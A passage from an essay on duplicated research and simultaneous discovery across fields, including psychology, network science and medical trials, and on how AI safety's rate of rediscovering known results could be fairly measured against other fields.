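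H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

Here n is the number of measures and each p is one measure's share of all uses. H is 100% if psychologists use every measure equally often and approaches 0% if one measure dominates. With four measures, for example, H is 12% if one accounts for 97% of uses and the others for 1% each. The actual H stayed high and fairly steady, whereas it would have fallen if the field had been agreeing on standards.

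Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the same researchers, reached a gloomier conclusion in *A Fragmented Field*. They combined two large databases covering about 30 years and found that psychologists publish thousands of new measures and *constructs* (the traits, attitudes or states that a scale is meant to measure) each year, and that use of them has become more fragmented. *Read my lips* (Bowling, Sessa and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same research, reports that the number of constructs in the psychology of work has more than doubled since 2013.

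None of these figures counts duplicates. A scale used only once may measure something no other scale does, and one published last year has had little time to be reused. Evidence of overlap has to come from comparing people's answers to different scales. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* did this for 34 common measures of romantic and other relationships, and found that a single general factor captured most of the variation in all of them. One factor shouldn't capture that much if the scales measure many distinct things.

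Even such comparisons can mislead in either direction. Random error in people's answers makes two scales look more different than they are. The correlation between two scales is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't error. If two scales measure exactly the same trait and each has a reliability of 0.7, their scores correlate at only 0.7. A researcher could easily take that for two related but separate traits. The opposite mistake is possible when people fill in all the questionnaires themselves, because someone in a cheerful mood may give favourable answers to everything. Bowling and colleagues discuss both problems, but think that the first explains more of the field's redundant constructs than careless definitions do.

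Between 2000 and 2002, different teams introduced three similar ideas about people who treat others badly at work: "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining". The teams may not have known of each other's projects, so this looks like the simultaneous discoveries in other fields. Divisions between disciplines also lead to duplication. Sociologists, political scientists and psychologists all study social class, and one review found at least 14 constructs under that heading, many of them partly redundant.

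Psychologists have known about renaming for about a century, so it probably persists because of rewards rather than ignorance. A paper that introduces a new construct can attract hundreds or thousands of citations, which helps its author get promoted and raises the journal's standing. A paper showing that two constructs are the same does less for both. *Beyond redundancy* points out that constructs keep multiplying even in areas with sophisticated statistics, so better methods alone seem unlikely to stop it. This includes embedding methods, which can find overlapping scales but can't make researchers abandon any of them.

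Some psychologists think the alarm is overdone. Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues argue in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (2024) that a scale often needs changes before it works in another language or age group. They add that rival theories of the same trait, such as psychopathy, may need different measures. Variety can also strengthen a finding. The agreement among the results of many different tests of general mental ability is one of the best reasons to think they measure something real.

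This defence works only if somebody compares the measures. Dozens of intelligence tests are useful because researchers know how closely they agree. Results from a scale that one team used once and nobody compared with others can't confirm or contradict another result. Iliescu and colleagues accept that unjustified variation is bad, and both sides want a public repository of measures. They disagree mainly about how much of the existing variety is justified, which can't be determined by counting scales.

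### Measuring whether a field has come together

These histories rely on someone's judgement that a field has merged. The physicist Luís Bettencourt, the historian of science David Kaiser and their colleagues looked for a way to measure this instead, by studying networks in which authors are points and co-authors are linked. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) describes two signs that a collection of teams has become a field.

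The network should first become denser as it grows. If N is the number of authors and E the number of links, then in most fields

E = E₀ × N^α

where E₀ and α are constants for that field. The average author has 2E/N co-authors, which is proportional to N^(α−1). If α is 1, that average stays the same however large the field gets. If α is more than 1, people have more co-authors as the field grows. In nanotechnology, where α is 1.36, the average rises by 28% each time the number of authors doubles.

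Once the average passes a certain threshold, scattered clusters join into one giant component, and chains of co-authors then connect nearly all authors in the field. Bettencourt and Kaiser found both signs in all nine fields in their 2015 study.

| Field | Authors | α | Authors when the giant component formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 66,629 | 1.05 | 18 |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | 61 |
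| Carbon nanotubes | 4,190 | 1.17 | 157 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | 228 |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 |
| Cosmic inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 |

The exception, from an earlier study published in 2009, was cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear fusion at room temperature. It had an α of about 1 and did not become denser. *Scale-free identity* (2024) notes that it was also the only field in that study that mainstream scientists considered "pathological".

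This result rests on a single failed field, cold fusion. The field may have stayed sparse because its researchers had no reliable method to share, or because most other scientists left when they couldn't reproduce the original experiment. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it would have to be applied to many more failed fields before a low α could count as a diagnosis.

Growing teams could also produce a high α. A paper with three authors creates three links, or one per author, while a paper with six creates 15, or 2.5 per author. If teams get larger over the decades, the network becomes denser even if no group works with another. The giant component is better evidence of collaboration between groups, because it requires people who have written with more than one team, but near the transition it may depend on very few of them. Bettencourt and Kaiser estimate that the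 networks at that stage resemble tight clusters arranged in a line, with only weak ties between neighbours.

Their nine fields include none of the five in the histories above. A connected network also doesn't necessarily prevent repetition, because people who write papers together can keep inventing new names for old methods. The test shows whether ideas could pass from one group to another through personal ties, but not whether they do.

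Nobody seems to have published the test for AI safety, but Roytburg and Miller's figures allow a rough estimate. In their data, 40% of pairs of safety authors were within seven steps of each other. If nearly all those pairs belong to a single cluster, it contains about 63% of the safety authors, since 0.63² is about 0.40. Counting any pairs linked by longer chains would raise that estimate. A large cluster has therefore probably formed, though one measurement can't show whether the network is getting denser.

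### Why some fields merged and others did not

| Field | What researchers found more than once | How the overlap came to light | What joined the groups or kept them apart | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary computation | Search by imitated selection; self-adjusting step sizes | Meetings, then comparisons part by part | A few groups, a common name, tools they could combine | About 25 years |
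| Adversarial machine learning | Ways to fool a classifier, including through a substitute | A survey by members of the older line | Different applications at first, then a shared subject | 9 years to the second line, 4 more to the survey |
| Network science | Growth in proportion to size | Two physicists' comparison of the models | Exact mathematics and plentiful new data | 44 years from Simon to Barabási and Albert, 2 more to the comparison |
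| Metaphor-named algorithms | Evolution strategies and other older methods | Formal analysis of one algorithm at a time | New names bring credit and cost little | Still going on |
| Psychology | Traits and scales under new names | Statistical comparison and counts of scales | New constructs bring citations; disciplines stay apart | About a century so far |

Proof that two results are the same doesn't explain why some fields came together and others stayed divided, since Weyland's proof about harmony search is as exact as the comparison between Simon's model and the web. A shared conference doesn't explain it either, since the older work on adversarial attacks had a workshop at NIPS six years before deep-learning researchers began studying the subject.

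The number of separate lines of research seems to matter more. Evolutionary computation had three or four groups to join, and a few dozen people could do most of that at a handful of meetings. Psychology and metaphor-based optimisation keep gaining new names, many of them from authors who don't belong to any distinct group. Meetings between groups can't bring those authors together, and critics who sort out the existing names will have more to deal with the next year.

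Researchers' rewards fit the same pattern. When the evolutionary groups merged, each gained methods and readers from the others. But someone who presents a scale or an algorithm as new usually loses citations to somebody else by admitting that it is an old one. AI safety has some of both conditions. There are only two interpretability communities, which have tools to exchange and have partly merged, but the field also takes in many newcomers who can make their names with a new term.

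Five cases are too few to test these explanations, and the division between the groups isn't clear. Harmony search repeated part of evolutionary computation after that field had come together. If we drew the boundaries more widely, the two could count as one field that came together and then kept repeating earlier work.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because people mostly write histories of fields that survived. Three of the many attempts to simulate evolution in the 1950s and 1960s became disciplines, and their founders and students wrote most of the accounts. Bettencourt and Kaiser's nine fields had also all grown large enough to be worth studying. Psychology's divisions attract attention because the field is so big, but a small field that split and then faded would probably have no historian.

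If fields that come together are more likely to have their histories written, those histories can make coming together look much more common than it is. Suppose that 100 young fields each contain groups that repeat one another's work, and that 30 of the fields come together. If half of those 30 get a written history but only a tenth of the other 70 do, there will be 15 histories of fields that came together and seven of fields that did not. A reader would conclude that about two-thirds of divided fields come together, when the true share is 30%.

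## When is duplicated work wasteful, and when is it useful?

By the early 1960s, research funders in both capitalist and communist countries wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication". In the United States, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange helped scientists avoid finishing a paper only to discover that someone else had done the work. Merton did not object to this. But people also expected the exchange to help funders fund fewer projects on the same problem, and he thought this could backfire.

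Cutting duplicated work can leave a problem unsolved. The argument for such cuts is that if three people make the same discovery, science would still have it without any two of them. Merton replied that this assumes somebody would have solved the problem anyway. A funder choosing in advance may see ten applicants, three of whom will succeed, and have no way to tell which three. If it pays for only one, it will probably pick one who fails.

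The argument for cuts also assumes that scientists notice every published result. Hardly anyone had noticed Mendel's laws before three botanists found them again, so the botanists were probably not superfluous.

Merton accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems, which any scientist who works on them seriously will solve. For harder problems, he proposed an optimum amount of redundancy, with enough independent attempts to bring the chance of success close to its maximum but not so many that the last one adds almost nothing. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how to calculate this optimum. A result with several discoverers is also more likely to be true and to be noticed, though he pointed out that scientists have sometimes made the same error independently.

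*The Matthew Effect in Science* argues that famous scientists' results are more visible than those of unknown scientists. If that is right, a second discovery is more useful when the first was made by someone unknown.

### How much another team adds

A simple version of Merton's calculation starts from each team's chance of solving a problem, p. If n teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

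1 − (1 − p)^n

If each team independently has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% with two teams and 59% with four. The eighth team raises it by only about four points, from 79% to 83%.

Whether those four points justify the expense depends on how much the answer is worth. If it is worth ten times the cost of a team, the best number of teams is four, because a fifth would add about eight points and would need to add ten to cover its cost. If it is worth a hundred times the cost, the best number is 14.

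Teams rarely work independently, though, because they read the same papers and tend to try the same approach. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that an approach can work, and if it can, each team that tries it has a 60% chance of success. Each team still has a 20% chance of success, but the teams now tend to fail together.

| Teams | Independent | All on one approach | Split between two approaches |
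|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| 4 | 59% | 32% | 48% |
| 8 | 83% | 33% | 54% |

Two teams with different approaches do better than eight teams with the same one.

Crowding also produces more multiples. When four teams work independently, at least two solve the problem in 18% of cases. When all four use the same approach, at least two solve it in 27% of cases, even though it is much less likely that any team solves it. Multiples make up 31% of solved problems in the independent case and 84% in the crowded one. A field with many simultaneous discoveries may therefore have too few approaches rather than too many people.

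Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether competition leads researchers to choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two rivals each pick a project, and the more similar the projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Society gains only from the better result, and the winner takes the whole reward. If one rival moves to a different approach, the other becomes more likely to succeed when the first fails. Society benefits, but the rival who moved gains nothing from this, so both choose projects that are too similar and duplicate each other's discoveries too often.

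Dasgupta and Maskin warned that multiples alone don't prove this, since some parallel work is worth having. Sharing the credit would not solve the problem. In a version of their model where both rivals are rewarded if both succeed, they still choose projects that are too alike, because each gains less from being the only one to succeed and so has less reason to try something different.

### Who takes the less promising approach

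Even when researchers agree on which approach is best, some of them still have to try the others. The philosopher Philip Kitcher doubted that scientists who cared only about finding the truth would do so. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and they all agree that X-rays give each of them a better chance. If they all use X-rays for that reason and the method fails, nobody will have tried building models.

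In one version of his model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability

P × (1 − e^(−kn))

where P is the method's best possible chance and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.5, and P is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. If all 20 use X-rays, they have a 50% chance of success. The best division is 11 on X-rays and 9 on models, which raises the chance to 79.5%.

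Ambition can bring the chemists close to that division. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. Chemists will then leave the popular method until nobody gains by switching, which happens with 13 on the popular method and 7 on the other. The community's chance of success is then 79.0%, almost as high as with the best division. The popular method still has two more people than it should, which fits Dasgupta and Maskin's finding that competitors don't spread out quite enough.

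Kitcher assumed that everyone knows each method's odds and can recognise a correct answer, and that the two methods never both work. In another version of the model, a method makes little progress until it has enough people. A large community can then get stuck on the popular method, because one person who leaves it achieves almost nothing. The head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole group to the other method at once.

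Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that the custom of giving the credit to whoever is first allocates researchers efficiently when a second success adds little. *Novelty versus Replicability* objects that this defence depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If many first results are wrong, a second team that gets the same answer adds a good deal.

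How much a duplicate study adds depends on whether the second team could make the same mistake as the first. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true, and an independent team would confirm it 80% of the time if true and 10% of the time if false. One confirmation raises the probability to 89%, a second to 98% and a third to nearly 100%. But if the second team shares a flaw in method with the first, and would confirm a false finding 60% of the time, its confirmation raises the probability only from 50% to 57%.

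Researchers can also give up a good idea too early because they all trust the same evidence. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the bacterium responsible poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

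*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests the philosopher Kevin Zollman's model of this kind of mistake. Researchers choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works 50.1% of the time. Each uses the treatment that currently looks better, then learns from their own results and their neighbours'. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck can turn the whole group against the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each researcher sees results from only two others, the group learns more slowly but more often settles on the better treatment. Zollman concluded that a community benefits from *transient diversity*, or temporary disagreement.

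Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with groups of up to 100 researchers and with new treatments that worked up to 70% of the time. Poor communication helped only when there were few researchers, small samples and a tiny difference between the treatments. Otherwise it slowed everyone down. AI safety's separate communities may protect the field from some shared mistakes, but this evidence suggests they do so only where the questions are very hard to settle.

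### When delay is expensive

Running several projects at once also saves time. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force to do this mainly when it wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) works through an example that Nelson published two years later. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design, and picks a good one if it has one.

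| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Two prototypes cost less in total than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best plan. Nelson compared only projects that run at the same time. Scherer added the plan in the last row, under which the Air Force starts another prototype only if the previous one disappoints. This plan is the cheapest and the slowest, and it is best if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

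The same reasoning applies to AI safety. Two funders can agree on a project's chance of success and still disagree about whether to pay for a second team, because one expects dangerous AI systems within a few years and the other expects them in several decades.

Parallel projects can be useful even when nobody knows in advance which will turn out to be superfluous. During the Second World War, the United States began with five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. An official who had chosen only one method in any of those years could easily have chosen badly.

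### Medical trials that repeated a known answer

Researchers have tried to estimate the cost of duplication since at least 1964, when Martyn surveyed 647 scientists in British industry, universities and government for *Unintentional duplication of research*. He put the rate of unintended duplication at more than double an earlier estimate of 10%, and its cost at millions of pounds. Such a cost estimate can show how much money went into repeated work, but not how much of that work was useless.

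Medicine has better evidence, because researchers run many trials of a drug to answer nearly the same question. Reviewers can combine the results in order of publication and see when the answer became clear.

In 2005, Dean Fergusson and colleagues reviewed 64 controlled trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. They found that the drug's effect on blood transfusions was clear by the twelfth trial, published in 1992, but researchers kept running more. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, the share of relevant earlier trials cited in new reports fell from a high of 33% to 10%, and only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial.

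Merton's idea of an optimum amount of duplication applies to checking an answer as well as to finding one. If the trials had all been the same size, the second would have narrowed the combined margin of error by 29%, the thirteenth by 4% and the sixty-fourth by less than 1%.

This neglect of earlier trials was common. In 2011, Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman examined 1,523 trials of many treatments and found that a typical report cited only about a fifth of the relevant earlier trials. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many existed. Researchers may have known of trials they didn't cite, so these figures don't show that every repeat was accidental.

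Doctors did need more research on aprotinin, but on questions the earlier trials had left open, namely its safety and how it compared with other drugs. According to NEJM Clinician, aprotinin and two other drugs had all reduced transfusions in trials against a placebo, but researchers had not compared the three well, and there were doubts about aprotinin's safety. A Canadian team co-led by Fergusson finally compared them in patients having high-risk heart surgery, and stopped enrolling early because more of those on aprotinin were dying. CTV News' *Anti-bleeding drug linked to higher death rate* reports that the team had enrolled 2,331 of a planned 3,000 patients by then, and that aprotinin cost $1,200 to $1,500 per patient, compared with about $150 for either alternative.

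Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou made a much broader claim in 2009, that about 85% of the money spent on medical research is wasted avoidably. They estimated that about half of what remains is lost at each of three stages, because studies are poorly designed, never published or reported in an unusable way. That leaves 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

That figure is a poor measure of duplication because ignoring earlier studies is only one of the design faults it covers. The calculation also treats a flawed study as worthless and assumes that the three losses are unrelated, although a careless team may well cause all three. If the same half of studies accounted for all three losses, the waste would be 50%.

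### Three questions to ask about a repeat

The botanists who rediscovered Mendel's laws helped genetics, while the later aprotinin trials added little about transfusions. Three questions separate cases like these:

1. Was the earlier answer reliable, and could the later researchers have found it?
2. Did the repeat add a check, or put the result in a more useful form?
3. What else could the same effort have bought?

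A fair judgment of researchers considers only what they could have known when they started. Whether a repeat is wasteful also depends on who does it. A project that would waste a month of a senior researcher's time may be a sensible first project for a beginner, who learns the techniques by doing it.

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* is a useful replication. The October papers were new, so nobody yet knew how reliable they were. Two teams had found the same effect independently but with the same method, so the same flaw could have misled both. The replication tested for one such flaw, that a model may tie whatever it learns to the wording of its training prompts. A third team that invented the method from scratch would probably have spent at least as much effort and overlooked the same problem.

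The sparse autoencoders of 2018 and 2023 are a more mixed case. Cunningham and colleagues could have found the 2018 paper, but they spent most of their effort on something it didn't cover. Any time they spent on training problems that the 2018 team had already solved was wasted, but nobody has reported how much that was. The 2018 team also missed out on some credit, which is unfair but didn't waste any research time.

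A longer search might have prevented the loss. A week of reading is worthwhile if it has a one-in-four chance of saving more than four weeks of work. But Cunningham and colleagues had already searched the literature and missed the paper, so another week may have had less than a one-in-four chance of finding it.

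## Could AI safety's rate be compared fairly with that of other fields?

To find out whether AI safety repeats known results unusually often, researchers would have to measure several fields in the same way, and no published study has done so. Two studies used methods close to this, though neither is about AI safety. *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature* (2025) used text embeddings to measure how similar about 53,000 papers in nine disciplines were to earlier research. It tested whether similarity predicts citations, which doesn't require similar papers to have the same results, since two papers can be very similar because they share a topic.

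Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries were about ten times rarer in AI research than in physics, but the comparison is shaky. Huang began with 483,809 pairs of ICLR papers whose future embeddings nearly coincided, though some of the closest pairs were unrelated. Huang then dropped pairs that shared an author, had too few citations or fitted no clear topic. That left 162 pairs, and only four of them were on the same topic. Huang confirmed one of the four, but it pairs a paper about robotic fitting tasks with a benchmark for dexterous robots, which don't sound much like the same discovery.

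The physics figure comes from Kim and colleagues, who checked only papers with more than 300 citations, and important results tend to have more discoverers. They also counted discoveries as independent when the authors mentioned their rivals in the text. Huang required that neither paper cite the other, which would exclude many of the pairs that Kim and colleagues accepted.

### Choosing the fields

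A fair study would first need to compare fields of similar age, size and growth. A field that grows more slowly takes in fewer newcomers and would probably have fewer rediscoveries for that reason alone. Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have nearly doubled every year, and few fields outside computing grow that fast. *Reproducibility* (2025) found that research output in information and computer science was growing about twice as fast as in any other domain it compared.

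The researchers could use older fields during their own booms, but people working in 2000 had worse search tools, which made earlier work harder to find. Including some fields of each kind would be safest.

The researchers should choose comparison fields by a rule that ignores how much repetition each field has. For example, they could list every field that doubled in size every year for three years and choose five at random. Network science, adversarial machine learning and evolutionary computation would be poor choices, even though their histories are well documented. People write about rediscovery in these fields because they found a lot of it there, so AI safety's rate would look low by comparison.

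Such a list could come from the Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters by their citations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has already used it to study AI safety in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. But if two communities don't cite each other's work, the map may show them as separate fields, and a study using it would then miss any repeats between them.

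Five comparison fields are much better than one, but AI safety could still rank highest by chance. If all six fields had the same true rate, AI safety would have the highest measured rate one time in six.

### Drawing the sample

The number of results needed from each field depends on how small a difference the study should detect. For two true rates p₁ and p₂, it is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

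The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 3% and 6%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 750 results per field. Telling 3% from 4% would take about 5,300 per field.

Missed repeats make the task harder. If the researchers find only half of the repeats in each field, they have to tell 1.5% from 3%, which takes about 1,530 results per field.

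It is better to take one result from each paper than to try to save work by taking five, because a team that missed an older literature probably missed it for all five. If the correlation between results from the same paper is 0.2, taking five from each multiplies the required sample by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,340 results.

Where the sample comes from matters as much as how large it is. Silva's list of 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 would be convenient, but 72% of the papers concern interpretability, red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) or alignment training, and the list includes no forum posts.

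Kirchner and colleagues' collection does include forum posts, though it ends in 2022 and would need extending. Given a random alignment paper and a random AI paper that alignment researchers had cited, their program for recognising alignment papers would rate the alignment paper higher 75% of the time. A list built this way would therefore contain many papers from outside the field. A few people also wrote a large share of the collection. Most authors had fewer than five items, but some had more than 60, so a random sample would partly measure the reading habits of a handful of people.

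Refereeing can also skew the comparison, because referees reject some repeats before publication. Huang found that 71% of 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. Suppose 6% of finished results in each of two fields repeat earlier work. If referees in one field reject half of those repeats, its published work will show a rate of about 3%. If the other field publishes on a forum without referees, it will show the full 6%. The study should therefore include rejected submissions wherever they are public.

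### Screening for earlier matches

Experts can't compare every result with everything published before it, so a program has to suggest likely matches. Suppose 30 of 1,000 results are repeats. A program that catches 80% of repeats would find 24 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 970 results, there would be about 49 false alarms, and only about a third of the flagged results would be repeats. Counting every flagged result as a repeat would give a rate of about 7% instead of the true 3%.

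Experts can remove the false alarms, but they never see the six repeats that the screen missed. This would matter less if the screen missed the same share in every field, but it will miss more where the old and new work use different words. Suppose two fields both have a true rate of 4%, and the screen catches 80% of repeats in one and 40% in the other. The measured rates will be 3.2% and 1.6%, a twofold difference that comes entirely from the screen.

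Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested how well language models could do this kind of work. They had a model write copies of 480 published papers, disguised as new research proposals, then asked two models from 2024 to detect the copying. Given both the proposal and its source, each model was right about 89% of the time. When they first had to find the source through an academic search engine, they were right only 51% and 69% of the time. Recognising a match was therefore easier than finding the earlier paper, so the two abilities need to be measured separately, although current models should search better.

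A screen's verdicts also depend on how the researchers phrase the question. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked six newer models which of two ideas was more novel. Telling a model that reviewers had found one of the ideas novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half the pairs. This added information made some models more accurate and others less. Supplying five related abstracts or more time to reason helped little.

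Asking the narrower question of whether a particular earlier paper contains a particular result should give steadier answers. The researchers could use the same model and wording for every field. *NoveltyScope* (2026) describes a program along these lines, which picks out at most two claimed contributions from a paper, searches for each separately, and checks any passage it quotes against the source. But the program searches only a fixed collection of papers, so a field would look more original if the collection were missing some of its papers.

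The researchers could estimate how many repeats the screen misses by having experts check a sample of the results it rejected. In the example above, a random sample of 100 would include none of the six missed repeats about half the time. Planting known repeats in each field and counting how many the screen catches would be more informative, as long as the planted repeats are about as hard to recognize as real ones.

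Using reviewers' novelty scores as the test would be a mistake. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) found that the ICLR papers reviewers agreed were most or least novel matched the accepted and rejected papers almost exactly. Some automatic measures seemed to detect novelty, but the correlations vanished when only accepted papers were compared, so the measures may have been detecting quality instead.

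### Judging the matches blind

Two experts should judge each match, one from the field with the earlier result and one from the field with the later one. Either may want the credit for their own field, so they should work from short descriptions without names, dates or specialised terms, though some will still recognise famous papers.

Simple agreement is a misleading way to report how well they did. Suppose two experts each judge 1,000 results and each call 30 of them repeats, but only 10 are on both lists. They agree on 96% of the results, because both called nearly everything new, yet they disagree about most of the repeats. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

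κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%. That gives a κ of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Similarly, Silva found that two language models agreed on 85% of papers when judging whether safety or ethics was a central aim, but κ was only 0.46.

Dropping the contested cases would make agreement look better, but a study of rediscovery would lose many of the partial matches that people argue about. Schopf and Färber (2026) dropped such cases in *Is this Idea Novel?* because they wanted clear examples for testing models. They removed every ICLR paper whose novelty scores differed by more than one point, which left 3,535 of 6,410. A study of rediscovery should keep the contested cases and report one rate for the cases both experts accept and another for the cases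 at least one accepts. In the example above, those rates are 1% and 5%.

Different fields will have different experts, and some will be stricter than others. If every expert also judges the same 50 practice pairs from a neutral subject, the researchers can see who is lenient and adjust for it. The workload is manageable. A professor who compared 30 pairs of ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues needed about five hours. At that pace, two experts could each spend about 36 hours judging the roughly 220 results flagged in four fields of 750 results each.

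A second panel could judge separately whether the later authors knew of the earlier work. This panel can't be blind, because it needs to see the reference list. It could look at citations, drafts and forum comments, and then ask the authors. Some authors will claim to have known a paper they missed, because overlooking it is embarrassing, and others will deny knowing one they should have credited.

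### Allowing for crowding and search

Even an accurately measured difference between two fields' rates may have little to do with how well researchers read the literature. In this invented example, researchers in both fields are equally likely to repeat earlier work on any given kind of problem.

| | Rate on crowded problems | Rate on other problems | Share of results on crowded problems | Overall rate |
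|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 8% | 2% | Two-thirds | 6% |
| Comparison field | 8% | 2% | One-sixth | 3% |

AI safety's overall rate is twice as high only because more of its researchers work on popular problems. The study could adjust for this by counting the teams that recently published on each problem and comparing problems with similar counts, though the counts would miss anyone who gave up or never published.

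Such an adjustment can also remove part of what the study set out to measure. It is fair to allow for crowding if people choose a problem because it is urgent. But if they crowd onto it because nobody told them that three other teams had already started, the crowding is a failure of communication. The study should report the rate both with and without the adjustment.

Fields also differ in how easy their older literature is to search. To measure this, the researchers could give trained searchers plain descriptions of old results and an hour to find each one. Patents offer a rough idea of how much access matters. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues of the US patent office's switch to publishing applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patent. Later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15%. If access matters about as much in research, differences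 in access could not explain one field having twice the rate of another.

Researchers comparing the rates should adjust only for obstacles to finding earlier work that a field didn't create. An AI safety researcher isn't to blame if a relevant economics paper from 1985 exists only in print. But if the earlier result is in an AI safety forum post under a name nobody else uses, the field itself made the result hard to find, so the comparison shouldn't be adjusted for that.

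### Estimating the cases nobody found

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many in the next catch have marks. The same method, *capture-recapture*, could estimate how many repeats both the experts and the screen missed. Suppose experts name 40 repeats from memory, the screen leads to 60 confirmed repeats, and 12 are on both lists. The screen found 12 of the experts' 40, or 30%. If its 60 repeats are also 30% of the total, there are 60 / 0.3 = 200 repeats. Together the two lists contain 88 of them, so both missed the other 112.

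This works only if the cases the experts know are no easier for the screen to find than other cases. Famous cases are probably easy for both to find, since experts remember them and many texts describe them. The figures below would produce exactly the same two lists.

| | Actual cases | Experts found | Screen found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Obscure | 400 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
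| All | 440 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

The true total is 440, but the method gives 200. Estimating famous and obscure cases separately gives the right answer here, though the estimate for obscure cases depends on an overlap of just two. If the overlap had been one, that estimate would have doubled to 800.

The estimate will instead be too high if experts mostly remember renamed ideas while the screen mostly finds results described in the same words, because their lists will overlap too little.

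### Why a list of complaints is no substitute

AI safety has plenty of named cases, but nobody has counted how many results people examined to find them.

One field can appear to repeat more work than another only because critics have examined more of its results. Suppose two fields have each produced 1,000 results, including 40 repeats. If critics have examined half of the first field's results and a tenth of the second's, they will know of about 20 repeats in the first and about four in the second.

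AI safety, and interpretability in particular, has probably had more than its share of this attention. NLP researchers knew the older methods and had good reason to look for repeats. Later histories such as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) repeat their complaint, which keeps it well known but adds no new cases.

Gupta and Pruthi's work shows that how much copying reviewers find depends on whether they are looking for it. In an earlier study, experts who reviewed AI-written research proposals for novelty and feasibility didn't notice that one closely followed a published method, with a "weighted adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". Gupta and Pruthi told their own experts to assume that the proposals were copied and to look for the source, and these experts found it. They examined 50 AI-written documents, and the source papers' authors confirmed substantial copying in 12 of them. But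 looking for copying also produced false accusations. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered the experts' score by at least two points on a five-point scale.

A fair comparison would therefore have equally suspicious people spend equally long on each field.

Mathematics has a rare example of a count with a known total. In October 2025, an online list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked 685 of 1,105 as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the solutions are scattered through the literature, so mathematicians have wasted effort on already-solved problems. They used GPT-5 to search for solutions and found published ones to ten problems that the list had not marked as solved.

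A community wiki now tracks AI work on the list. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports the wiki's figures as of June 2026. In 81 cases, an AI produced a result with little human help and nobody had pointed to comparable work beforehand. People later found comparable work in 24 of those cases, or 30%.

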